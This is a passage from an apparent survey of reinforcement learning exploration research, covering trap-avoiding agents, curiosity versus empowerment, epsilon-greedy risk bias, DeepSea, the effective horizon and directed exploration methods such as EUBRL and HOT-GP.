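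Cohen and colleagues tested three asymptotically optimal agents, one of them based on Thompson sampling, on a ten-by-ten grid. About a fifth of the cells held traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. All three agents explored until they fell into one. A fourth agent, Mentee, handed control to a mentor whenever it expected to learn enough from doing so. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the other three agents and more than its mentor, and it gave up control on only about 7 percent of steps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee had a mentor, but it does show that an agent can respond to epistemic uncertainty by asking for help instead of exploring the unknown itself.

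Plaut and colleagues later proved that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when mistakes are permanent and the number of states is infinite. Their proof assumes that a mentor is available to ask and that the agent can apply what it has learned in one state to similar states.

### Curiosity, lava and control

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) measured how much danger an agent runs into by seeking information. Their grid contained ordinary floor, walls, ice that made the agent slip at random, and lava that ended the episode. The agent started in a corner whose only exit was a gap between walls and lava. It could reach the larger area beyond by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer route that avoided the ice.

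The simplest agent recorded its position and direction and counted how often each action led to each outcome. The researchers ran it for 10,000 steps, in five separate rounds, with various rewards. When rewarded only for expected information gain, it discovered more of the grid than with any other reward, but it often slipped from the ice into the lava and died.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for *empowerment*, a measure of how much control its actions give it over its next state. Empowerment is high where different actions reliably lead to different places and low on ice. With this reward alone, the agent never died, but only because it never left its starting position. When they added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid, avoided places it had found it could not control, and discovered more states per death.

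The information-seeking agent had little incentive to avoid dying. Its only reward was information, so the lava carried no penalty beyond the loss of the rest of the episode. The agent also treated the ice as something it could learn to predict, which no amount of practice would allow, so some of its deaths came from mistaking aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. A better uncertainty estimate would presumably have kept it off the ice sooner, but would not have given it a reason to avoid lava.

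Empowerment does not measure harm either. It worked here because the agent fell into lava from the same places where it lost control. The agent would have avoided a slippery floor just as much if nothing dangerous were nearby. The combined reward had a similar but weaker effect on Dreamer, a more complex agent that learned its own description of the grid from images.

### A cue that costs something to read

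A cue separates checking from avoidance more clearly than a trap does, because reading it is safe and takes only time or effort. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built a small maze around the choice between checking and avoidance. One of two places is the goal, and the agent doesn't know which. With the controls at their most reliable setting, the agent gets a reward of 1 for ending at the goal and −1 for ending in the wrong place. A safe exit gives 0.33. The agent can also use a step to read a cue, which reveals the goal and then moves the agent to a random location.

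Choosing between the two places at random would give an average reward of 0, so taking the safe exit is better than guessing, and reading the cue is better than either. An agent that merely avoids the unfamiliar takes the exit and misses about two-thirds of the available reward.

Nuijten and de Vries compared active-inference planners over 100 episodes each. Two planners without information terms never read the cue. One took the safe exit every time. The other gambled, reached the goal in 44 percent of episodes and averaged −0.12. A planner with information terms read the cue every time, reached the goal in 98 percent of episodes and averaged 0.97.

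Checking helps only if the agent can plan to act differently depending on the result. Another planner had the same information terms but could not make its planned actions depend on what it would find. It also read the cue in every episode, but it reached the goal in only 1 percent of them.

Checking the cue in this maze took little effort. *D-World* counts the time a robot needs to plan a probe, carry it out and update its model with the result. Suppose a robot's next grasp has a 90 percent chance of success, and a failure would waste 50 seconds. Even a perfect probe would save only 5 seconds on average, so a probe that takes 8 seconds is not worth making. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) reports a simulation in which the benefit of probing depended on a parameter of the task. At low values, the drawbacks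 of probing outweighed the value of the information, and at high values, a controller that made no deliberate probes did about equally well.

Even a small probe can do too much harm if the aim is to limit the worst possible outcome. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) considers a controller that holds a system near zero while an adversary disturbs it. The controller starts with a large uncertainty Δ about how the system behaves. If it makes a probe of size η before it has any information, the worst-case deviation from zero rises by at least ηΔ (1.5 when Δ = 3 and η = 0.5), because the unknown dynamics amplify the probe one step before the controller can use what it reveals. The best controller by this standard therefore never probes a system that has so far stayed at zero, but waits for a disturbance and learns from that. Avoiding harm rules out checking here only because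 the controller prepares for an adversary that always does its worst.

### A safe reward beside an unknown one

An agent may also have to choose between a good option it knows well and one it knows little about. An agent that avoids the unfamiliar would stay with the known option, while an optimistic agent would try the other, at least for a while. A Bayes-optimal agent uses its beliefs to weigh what it might learn against the reward it would give up, so it may choose either option.

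Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent first explores and later stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50 percent chance to this moment never coming and a 25 percent chance to it having already come. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, and they scale values so that a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5.

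If the agent tries action 1 once at the start and goes back to action 0 if it fails, the plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so exploring is worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay has risen to at least 102/103. Another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and the same limit applies at every later step, because choosing action 0 gives the agent no information about action 1. The agent therefore keeps choosing action 0 forever, still uncertain whether action 1 would give reward. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will never find out, which is why Bayes-optimal agents need not be asymptotically optimal.

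Nothing in this example can hurt the agent. It stops exploring because another try would probably lose more reward than it gains, and an agent with a higher discount factor would have reason to continue longer. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable given their theorem, because the alternative is to keep trying things until one is fatal.

An agent can also behave as though it disliked risk without having any representation of risk. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this can happen with epsilon-greedy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives a random reward between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. An agent indifferent to risk would choose each about half the time. Under epsilon-greedy, the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 1 if ε falls towards zero slowly enough that the agent never stops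 exploring.

The cause is a bias in the agent's sampling. After bad luck with the risky action, the agent rarely chooses it, so it collects few results that would correct its low estimate. After good luck, it keeps choosing the action, and the new results soon correct an estimate that is too high.

The proof tracks the running total of rewards from the risky action. While the total is above zero, the agent chooses the risky action with probability 1 − ε/2, so the total changes on almost every step. Below zero, the agent chooses it with probability only ε/2, so with ε = 0.01 the total changes about once in 200 steps. The total has no tendency to rise or fall, and the chance that it stays above zero for n changes in a row is roughly 1/√(πn), or about 6 percent for n = 100. It therefore soon drops below zero, then takes a very long time to climb back. As ε shrinks, the climb takes even longer,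 until the agent almost always chooses the safe action.

The full result requires that the safe action always give the same reward and that the other actions' rewards be spread symmetrically around their averages. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the aversion to risk was weaker when the safer action's reward also varied. They also found that the bias could last a long time even when the risky action was better on average.

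Epsilon-greedy avoids aleatoric variability in the rewards here, but only because it fails to check again. Haupt and Narayanan showed that a large enough optimism bonus makes the agent indifferent to risk, since the bonus brings the agent back to correct its estimate. Adding uncertainty-driven exploration can therefore remove a kind of caution that the random explorer had by accident.

### Seeking information and avoiding random transitions

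Some agents that minimise expected free energy appear to combine checking with avoidance. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a grid with two routes to a goal worth 1. On the shorter route, some cells moved the agent at random and could send it to a dead end with a penalty of 1. The longer route had no such cells. The agent took the longer route every time and averaged 1.00 over 100 episodes. A comparison agent without the information-related terms tried the shorter route and averaged 0.22. In a second test, agents with a limited field of view had to find a key. The expected-free-energy agent saw it after 1.28 steps on average, compared with 2.0 for the comparison agent.

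The agent took the detour to avoid known randomness that could lead to a bad place. The researchers gave both agents the exact probabilities of every move, so there was nothing to learn about the random cells, and epistemic uncertainty about them cannot explain the detour.

Nuijten and de Vries break expected free energy into parts that make the source of the caution clearer. *Risk* is the gap between the states a plan is likely to produce and the states the designer prefers. *Ambiguity* is how little the observations along the way would reveal about the agent's state. *Novelty* is how much the agent would learn about how its environment works, and it counts in a plan's favour. The agent in the grid had no novelty term because it already knew how its environment worked. A plan that crosses the random cells has a good chance of ending somewhere other than the goal, so it scores badly on risk.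 Ambiguity may also have contributed, because the grid had noisy observations and the experiment did not separate the effect of ambiguity from that of risk.

The comparison agent had the same goal but planned too optimistically because, when working out which actions fit with reaching the goal, it treated lucky moves as if it could choose them. The extra terms corrected this. The avoidance therefore came from a preference about where to end up and a realistic forecast of where each route could lead. An expected-free-energy agent with no preferences, like the one that surveyed the simulated buildings, would have had no such reason to avoid the dead end.

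These agents also don't avoid all randomness. In the maze with the cue, the successful planner passed up a guaranteed payoff of 0.33 in every episode and let the cue move it to a random location, because it could still reach the goal from there.

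## How far random exploration reaches, and what makes a reward shallow

An agent that explores by random actions finds a reward only if it happens to take a sequence of actions that leads there. This is likely when the sequence is short, and the probability falls exponentially as the sequence gets longer. A *shallow reward* is one that a few random deviations from the agent's current behaviour are likely to reach.

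### The DeepSea grid

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepSea, a test environment with the opposite of a shallow reward. The agent starts each episode in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. Each move to the right has a penalty of 0.01/N, and a move to the left has none. An agent that moves right at all N steps gets a reward of 1. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell but stays fixed between episodes, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

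An agent that picks actions uniformly at random makes N correct choices in a row with probability 1/2ᴺ, which is 1/32 for N = 5 and about one in a million for N = 20. Over the 10,000 episodes that Osband and colleagues allow, it would reach the reward about 300 times in a 5-row grid but would have only a 1 percent chance of reaching it even once in a 20-row grid.

Epsilon-greedy does far worse. Until the agent finds the reward, it learns only that moving right is penalized, so its greedy choice is to move left, which usually undoes any progress its random steps have made. With ε = 0.1, it moves right with probability 0.05 at each step. The probability of five such moves in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times lower than under uniform random play.

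A directed agent needs far fewer episodes, because a 20-row grid has only 400 cells and 800 combinations of cell and action. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that in an environment without randomness, R-max needs at most one episode for each combination. That is at most 800 episodes here, compared with about a million for uniform random play. Because of this contrast, DeepSea is still used to test exploration. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) removes the rewards from a 50-row version and measures how much of the grid an agent visits. Random play would reach the bottom right corner of that grid about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

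### Counting deviations

Suppose an agent needs to make d particular deviations from its greedy policy to reach a reward. If it has A actions to choose from, epsilon-greedy makes each deviation with probability ε/A, so the agent needs roughly (A/ε)ᵈ episodes. With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Deviations needed | Episodes with 2 actions | Episodes with 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
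| 3 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 100 million |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 10 quadrillion |

A reward can be far from the start and still be shallow, because d depends on what the agent already does. If a demonstration had taught the DeepSea agent to move right in the first 18 of 20 rows, it would need only two deviations. It would find the reward in about 1,000 episodes. (The table's figure of 400 leaves out the chance that a stray random move spoils one of the other 18 steps.)

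Finding a reward also helps only if it leads the agent to a better policy than its current one. An environment therefore has a simple exploration structure for a random explorer if changing a few actions is enough to improve on any suboptimal policy the agent might settle on. DeepSea lacks this structure because an agent that has settled on moving left must change every action before it gains anything.

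### When a random walk reaches everything

The strictest condition for guaranteeing that random exploration works is that it reach every part of the environment. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) studies an agent that acts uniformly at random for a fixed period and then only exploits. The analysis uses the *covering length* L, the number of steps after which the agent has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state. Earlier theory had shown that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q(s, a) from experience, needs a number of steps polynomial in L, so random exploration is efficient if L is polynomial in the size of the environment.

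Liu and Brunskill bound L using two properties of a random walk through the environment. The first, φ(s), is the share of its time that the walk spends in state s in the long run. The second, λ, is small if the environment has a bottleneck that the walk rarely passes through. (Formally, λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the walk's Laplacian, a matrix built from its transition probabilities.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

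L ≲ (A/λ) × the sum of 1/φ(s) over all states

Two corridors with 21 positions each illustrate this bound. In both, one action moves the agent a step to the right. In the first corridor, the other action moves it a step to the left, and random play takes 420 steps on average to get from the left end to the right end. In the second, the other action returns the agent to the left end, and random play takes about 2.1 million steps on average. The shortest path is 20 steps in both corridors, so distance does not explain the difference. In the second corridor, the random walk spends about half as much time at each position as at the one before, so φ at the right end is tiny.

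The first corridor has what Liu and Brunskill call *locally symmetric actions*, meaning that every action that leads from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. In that case φ(s) cannot fall much below 1/(SA) for any of the S states. Most grid worlds have locally symmetric actions. Liu and Brunskill argue that the Atari game Pong approximately has them too, if we ignore the ball's speed and the walls and assume a predictable opponent. Montezuma's Revenge is more like the second corridor, because a player who dies goes back to the start. This fits the early results with DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning that explores by epsilon-greedy. DQN learned Pong fairly easily but struggled with Montezuma's Revenge.

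The conditions are sufficient but far from necessary for random exploration to work. They don't depend on rewards, so an environment with millions of remote states has a huge covering length even if the best reward is one step from the start. They also require every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out traps.

### The nearest better policy

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, consider both the rewards and the agent's current policy. They point out that an agent can find out that its current policy is poor by discovering any better policy, even if it isn't the best one, and that a small improvement nearby can be easier to detect than a large one far away.

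Let π be the agent's greedy policy and π′ any other policy. An exploring agent mostly follows π, so it visits the places that π′ would visit less often than π′ itself would. Let c be the smallest number, no less than 1, such that neither π nor π′ visits any state and action more than c times as often as the exploring agent does at the same step of an episode. The *myopic exploration gap* is

α = the largest value of (V(π′) − V(π))/√c over all policies π′

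where V is the average total reward per episode. The gap is large if a much better policy is close to what the agent already does.

Dann and colleagues prove that the agent follows policies with a gap of at least α in no more than about

N²D/α²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. N is the number of steps per episode. D measures how varied the agent's possible value functions are, and for an agent that stores a separate value for each state and action it is at most about SA. They also construct environments in which epsilon-greedy needs at least about S/α² episodes, so the dependence on α cannot be improved in general.

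The 5-row DeepSea grid shows that the gap reflects how hard it is to reach the reward by random exploration. If the greedy policy always moves left, the only better policy always moves right, and c is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Ignoring the small penalties, α is 1/√3,200,000, so 1/α² is 3.2 million, which is the average number of episodes epsilon-greedy needs to reach the reward.

In the worst case c is (A/ε)ᴺ, but it is often much smaller. If the agent's actions affect its immediate reward but not the next state, c is at most A/ε, because the agent passes through the same states whatever it does.

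The theory also bounds the regret of epsilon-greedy. If improving on any suboptimal policy takes at most about h deviations, and the designer sets ε to suit the number of episodes T, regret grows no faster than about T to the power (h + 1)/(h + 2). The exponent is 2/3 for h = 1 and 6/7 for h = 5. The best directed algorithms guarantee an exponent of 1/2 in a finite environment. They therefore have the better guarantee over a long enough run, even where rewards are as shallow as possible, but the run may have to be very long if the environment has many states.

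The gap is hard to compute for a real task. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that it can make an easy environment look impossible. In their example, an agent that always goes left earns N, and one that always goes right earns N − 1. An agent that follows the rewards at each step earns N. But Dann and colleagues' analysis cannot rule out that the agent settles on the right-hand path. From there it would have to change all N actions to do better, so the bound is exponential in N. The objection is fair when the goal is to predict typical performance. Still, an epsilon-greedy agent that did settle on the right-hand path would be stuck there for a very long time.

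### Frequent rewards are not always shallow

The frequency of rewards does not always predict how hard a task is for random exploration, although practitioners often say that frequent rewards make it easy and infrequent ones make it hard. Dann and colleagues show this with a grid that takes at least 13 steps to cross. The goal gives a large reward in every version of the task. In one version, it is the only reward. In another, a trail of small rewards leads to the goal. In a third, the trail leads to the wrong corner.

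Suppose there are four possible moves, ε is 0.1, and the breadcrumbs are two steps apart. With no breadcrumbs, 1/α² is about 3 × 10²¹ for many of the policies the agent might start with. With a trail to the goal, it never exceeds about 1.1 million, because any suboptimal policy misses a breadcrumb or the goal and could reach it by changing at most two actions. With a trail to the wrong corner, the agent improves just as easily until it has learned to collect every breadcrumb, and then 1/α² jumps to 3 × 10²¹. The large reward is then as deep as it is with no breadcrumbs, even though the agent gets rewards more often.

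A reward can also be infrequent and shallow. Suppose an agent chooses one of two doors and then walks down a corridor for 50 steps, with no further choices to make, before it gets the episode's only reward. It has to deviate from its usual choice only once to find out what is behind the other door.

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent. A standard method, *potential-based shaping*, adjusts the rewards along the way without changing any policy's total. Because the myopic exploration gap depends on these totals, shaping does not change the gap in an environment small enough for a table of values. Shaping still often speeds up learning in practice, which Dann and colleagues attribute to the values the agent assigns to actions it has never tried.

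One example is a tree in which the agent chooses between two branches at each of N steps and only one path is correct. With shaping, the correct first action gives a reward of 1, and leaving the correct path later gives −1. If untried actions start with a value of 0, every wrong turn soon looks worse than the untried alternative, and epsilon-greedy learns the path in roughly N/ε episodes, or about 200 for 20 steps and ε = 0.1. If untried actions start at −1, a wrong turn looks no worse than the alternative, and the agent needs at least about 2ᴺ⁻² episodes, or 260,000 for 20 steps. So some of the apparent success of random exploration with shaped rewards is due to optimism about untried actions.

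### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for common features in the tasks that deep reinforcement learning solves. They built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. For each one they computed a complete table of states, transitions and rewards. The largest tables have tens of millions of states.

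With the tables, they could calculate exactly how good each action is if the agent acts at random from then on. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always took the best action by this measure would be optimal. They also ran PPO, a popular deep-learning algorithm that explores by sampling actions from its own policy. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

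This suggested a very simple learning algorithm, which they named GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings: how many steps k to look ahead, and how many random trials m to run. It builds a plan one action at a time:

1. From the point the plan has reached, list every possible sequence of k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes. In each, follow the plan so far, take the k actions, and then act at random until the end.
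3. Average the reward that each sequence led to.
4. Add the first action of the best sequence to the plan, and repeat from the new point.

The plan has N actions, and each requires m episodes of N steps for each of Aᵏ sequences. The total is N²Aᵏm steps. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as N² × A^H, where

H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the lowest value of H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It measures how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide, with the extra trials counted as additional steps of search. In the worst case it is about N, the length of the episode.

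The number of trials, m, depends mainly on how clearly random play separates the best action from the others. If their average returns differ by Δ, m has to grow roughly as 1/Δ² in the worst case. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, this gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2 and a learning time of at most 180 million steps. That bound is loose, since PPO and DQN each took fewer than 1.5 million steps, but it is far tighter than the general worst-case bound of about 10²⁵.

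### Two small grids and a tree

One of the MiniGrid environments is a small empty room. The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a green square within 100 steps. For tasks like this, in which the only reward is for reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2N)/p)

Here p is the lowest probability that random play will reach the goal from any situation and action where the goal is still reachable. In this room p is about 1/729, the chance of picking correctly among three options six times in a row, which gives H ≤ 8.52. A more careful calculation lowers the bound to 1.64. That corresponds to looking one step ahead and running two random trials per action, or about 60,000 steps of experience in total. Nearly every action leaves the agent plenty of time to reach the goal by chance, so the reward is shallow even though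 the agent gets it only once per episode.

In the 20-row DeepSea grid, the effective horizon is about 20, and GORP needs about 420 million steps. The small penalty for moving right adds to the difficulty. At the first step, the penalty is 0.0005, while moving right raises the chance of getting the reward under random play by less than 0.000002. Moving left therefore has the higher average reward in random trials, however many GORP runs. GORP has to look 13 steps ahead before moving right has the higher average. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large enough decoy reward can make any search shorter than the whole episode fail. In their example, a wrong first action gives an immediate reward of 0.75, while a single sequence of actions gives 1 at the end of the episode.

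R-max would need at most 16,000 steps in the same DeepSea grid. A long effective horizon means that a task is hard for random exploration, but it may still be easy for a directed agent. DeepSea is easy for R-max because many routes pass through the same cells, so what the agent learns on one route helps on others. A record of visited states is much less useful if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every algorithm, directed or not, needs on the order of A^H steps in at least one environment of this kind with effective horizon H.

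A large tree can also be easy for random exploration. Suppose there are 20 steps with two actions each, and every sequence leads to a different state. The correct sequence gives a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that leaves it gets no further reward. GORP needs one random trial per action, or 800 steps in total. If the environment instead gives all the accumulated reward at the end of the episode, GORP still needs 800 steps, because the total for each trial is the same.

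R-max's guarantee is much worse here, because it allows for trying all of the roughly 2 million state-action pairs. The agent itself might do better, depending on the maximum reward it assumes for a single step. If it correctly assumed a maximum of 1, each reward of zero would lower the most that a branch could still yield, and the agent would soon find the path. If it assumed a maximum of 2, it would try thousands of worthless actions before settling on the path.

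### How well the effective horizon predicts learning time

Laidlaw and colleagues computed several measures of difficulty for the BRIDGE environments and compared them with the number of steps PPO and DQN took to find an optimal policy. The table gives the rank correlations, which would be 1 if a measure put the environments in the same order as the step counts.

| Measure of difficulty | PPO | DQN |
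|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Search depth, ignoring all later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| R-max's guarantee | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| General worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Learning time of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon predicted the learning times of PPO and DQN about as well as each algorithm's learning time predicted the other's. With a cut-off chosen to fit the results, it also correctly predicted in 86 percent of cases whether an algorithm would succeed within 5 million steps. Always guessing success would have been right 61 percent of the time for PPO and 75 percent for DQN.

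It was less reliable at predicting how much reward shaping would help. Across 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The simpler measure that ignores later rewards did better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70.

BRIDGE probably contains more shallow rewards than the full games do. To keep the tables manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and in most of the Atari games the agent chose an action only twice a second. The agent therefore needs fewer choices to reach a reward. But GORP also did well on seven full-length Atari games. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three others.

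PPO and DQN both explore at random, and the comparison included no directed agents. It therefore shows which tasks random exploration can solve, but not how much sooner a directed agent would have solved them.

### Randomness, images and robot arms

GORP relies on returning to exactly the same state by repeating the same actions, which is impossible if the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an algorithm called SQIRL. It also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward that random play will bring from each state and action. It then improves those predictions by a few steps of lookahead and picks the action with the highest result. The matching definition of the effective horizon is

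H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

where Δ is the smallest difference between the best and second-best action after k steps of lookahead, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With three actions, a difference of 0.1 adds about 4.2 to the horizon and a difference of 0.01 adds about 8.4.

Some versions of the BRIDGE environments have a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action at each step. In more than half of these, an agent could still earn at least 95 percent of the optimal reward by always choosing the action that would score best if every later action were random. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. PPO or DQN also solved some that SQIRL could not, so looking a few steps beyond random play does not account for all of their success.

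*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a possible reason why it accounts for so much. The paper suggests that deep-learning agents roughly approximate a policy that picks the actions most likely to precede a good outcome under existing behaviour, without allowing for better choices later. In 140 small, randomly chosen MDPs, a measure of how inconsistent such a policy is with its own later choices rose with the estimated effective horizon.

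All measures computed from a table of states leave out what the agent perceives. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on environments with identical states, actions and rewards, but gave it either a short list of numbers or an image as input. The choice of input often affected DQN's performance more than the difficulty of the underlying environment did. They tested older measures, such as the distance between states, and not the effective horizon, but GORP's effective horizon would also be the same for both versions because it depends only on the table.

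Sampling random play can also give a misleading estimate of a task's difficulty. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested two measures that use thousands of neural networks with random weights to calculate how strongly the weights affect the reward. One measure rated a robot arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other rated a task with reward only at the target as easier than the same task with reward for getting closer. Both results contradict what robotics researchers know about these tasks. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the measures fail because random weights rarely produce a policy that solves the task. Estimating an effective horizon from samples of random play would have a similar problem, because a reward too deep for any sample to reach looks the same as no reward.

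## Where checking unfamiliar parts pays

Directed exploration helps most when a reward is many steps away but the environment is small enough for an agent to check place by place. It can also help an agent that faces dead ends, must give something up to see its rewards, or will later meet a different task. The evidence is better for some of these cases than for others, because the agents being compared often differ in more than how they explore.

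### A deep reward among few states

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, compared two agents on a 30-row DeepSea grid, where the only large reward comes after 30 correct moves in a row. Each agent had 10,000 episodes. DQN, which explored with epsilon-greedy, failed to solve the task. Their own agent, Epistemic Q-Learning, explored with Thompson sampling and got the reward in more than 70 percent of its episodes over 30 runs, including those it spent searching.

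Epistemic Q-Learning estimates how uncertain it is about every weight θ in its network. For each weight, it keeps a running average f of the squared gradient, which shows how strongly the data constrain that weight. Before each episode it draws a new value for every weight:

θ′ = θ + z/√(nωf)

Here z is random noise from a standard normal distribution, n is the number of steps so far, and ω sets how much the agent explores. A small constant added to f prevents division by zero. The agent then acts greedily with the drawn network for the whole episode, and it also uses drawn networks to compute its learning targets. When Schmitt and colleagues made the agent choose actions epsilon-greedily, its score on a set of 62 exploration tasks fell. The score fell much further when they instead removed the drawn networks from the learning targets.

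Even with ε = 1, DQN would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the reward in 10,000 episodes, so tuning can't explain its failure. But DQN is a weak baseline on this grid, which Osband and colleagues designed to defeat random exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, which directs its exploration with an ensemble of 20 networks, is a stronger baseline. Epistemic Q-Learning only matched its exploration score, though with a twentieth of the parameters.

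Epistemic Q-Learning did much worse when its network used ReLU units, a common type whose gradient is zero for all negative inputs. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that these zero gradients interfere with the uncertainty estimate. Both directed agents did slightly worse than DQN on a group of tasks that vary the scale of the rewards.

### A nearer reward that is good enough

Ma and Lee presented EUBRL, the Bayesian algorithm in which uncertainty gradually gives way to estimated reward, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The agent plans with this reward for each action:

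(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E, where P = E/E_max

E is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the action, and E_max is the largest value E can take. If E_max is 1 and E falls as 1/√n, the estimated reward has no weight after one visit, half the weight after four visits and 90 percent after 100. An ordinary exploration bonus gives the estimate full weight from the start, even though the first few rewards can be misleading.

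For an agent that never resets, Ma and Lee prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²

with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The first term matches the best possible worst case, but the second is larger until T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ). With 400 states, two actions and γ = 0.99, that takes about 13 billion steps, so the guarantee gives little information about short experiments.

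The experiments included a control agent that plans with its average beliefs and has no bonus for uncertainty. The table gives total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged across 500 runs.

| Agent | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| R-max | 3,090 | 394 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| No uncertainty bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

In Loop, two circular routes of five steps start from the same state. One gives a reward of 2 per lap and the other gives 1. An agent that knew this from the start would earn 400, and one that always took the poorer route would earn 200. The agent without a bonus earned 233, so in most runs it probably found the poorer route first and stayed with it. R-max did almost as well as EUBRL, which suggests the benefit came from checking both routes rather than from the particular way EUBRL measures uncertainty.

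The bonus mattered less in Chain, a line of five states with a large reward at the far end. Actions there have random outcomes, which may have moved the agent along the line even without deliberate exploration.

Ma and Lee also built a harder environment, LazyChain, in which the agent starts in the middle of a line, N moves from either end. Each move except the last has a penalty of 1. The left end gives N − 1, so a trip there earns 0 in total. The right end gives 2N − 1, so a trip there earns N. Doing nothing also earns 0, which is better than any unfinished trip, so exploring looks pointless until the agent reaches the right end. EUBRL solved this task more reliably and with less experience than the other agents, even when the moves were very noisy.

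Some of EUBRL's lead may come from its prior beliefs. On a noisy version of DeepSea, an agent with a more exploratory prior solved every run, and on LazyChain, an agent that pooled what it learned about movement across all states needed fewer steps. A bad prior can also make the method fail. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two options in which the agent starts with a wrong belief and so little uncertainty that it is likely to keep choosing the worse option indefinitely.

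### Dead ends

A comparison in two mazes is cleaner because the agents share the same kind of model and the same learning algorithm. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, trained agents that build a model of the maze to predict the next position and the reward, with a measure of uncertainty for both. The agents learn a policy from experience generated by the model, using SAC, a standard algorithm that keeps their actions partly random.

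The greedy agent practises on the model's average predictions, so it explores only through SAC's randomness. The optimistic agent, HOT-GP, generates each imagined step differently:

1. It draws a reward from the upper part of the range the model considers plausible, above a chosen percentile.
2. It moves to the position the model expects, given that reward.

The second step links the high reward to a place where the agent might get it. The percentile starts at 10 and rises during training to 30, 50 or 70, so the agent becomes more optimistic as its model improves.

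In both mazes, the agent gets a reward of 1 near a target, whose position varies, and no reward elsewhere. The greedy agent learned as quickly and as well as HOT-GP in a simple U-shaped maze, but it learned nothing useful in a larger maze with several dead ends. The most optimistic version of HOT-GP did best in the larger maze.

An agent in a dead end has to retrace its steps before it can find anything new. If the model's average prediction is roughly zero reward everywhere, a greedy agent won't have a reason to do this, but an agent that is optimistic about unvisited places will.

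The second maze also has longer routes than the first, so distance may account for some of the difference. Bayrooti and colleagues ran only five seeds on it and ten on the U-shaped maze. They tried three levels of optimism and set other parameters partly by trial and error, while the greedy agent had no exploration setting to adjust. This tuning could have inflated HOT-GP's lead, but it is less likely to explain why the greedy agent matched HOT-GP in one maze and was useless in the other.

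The experiment is less informative about Thompson sampling, because the agent labeled Thompson sampling also drew optimistic rewards. It differed from HOT-GP only in drawing the next position at random instead of taking the expected one. In the larger maze, it initially performed about as well as the best version of HOT-GP, then got worse.

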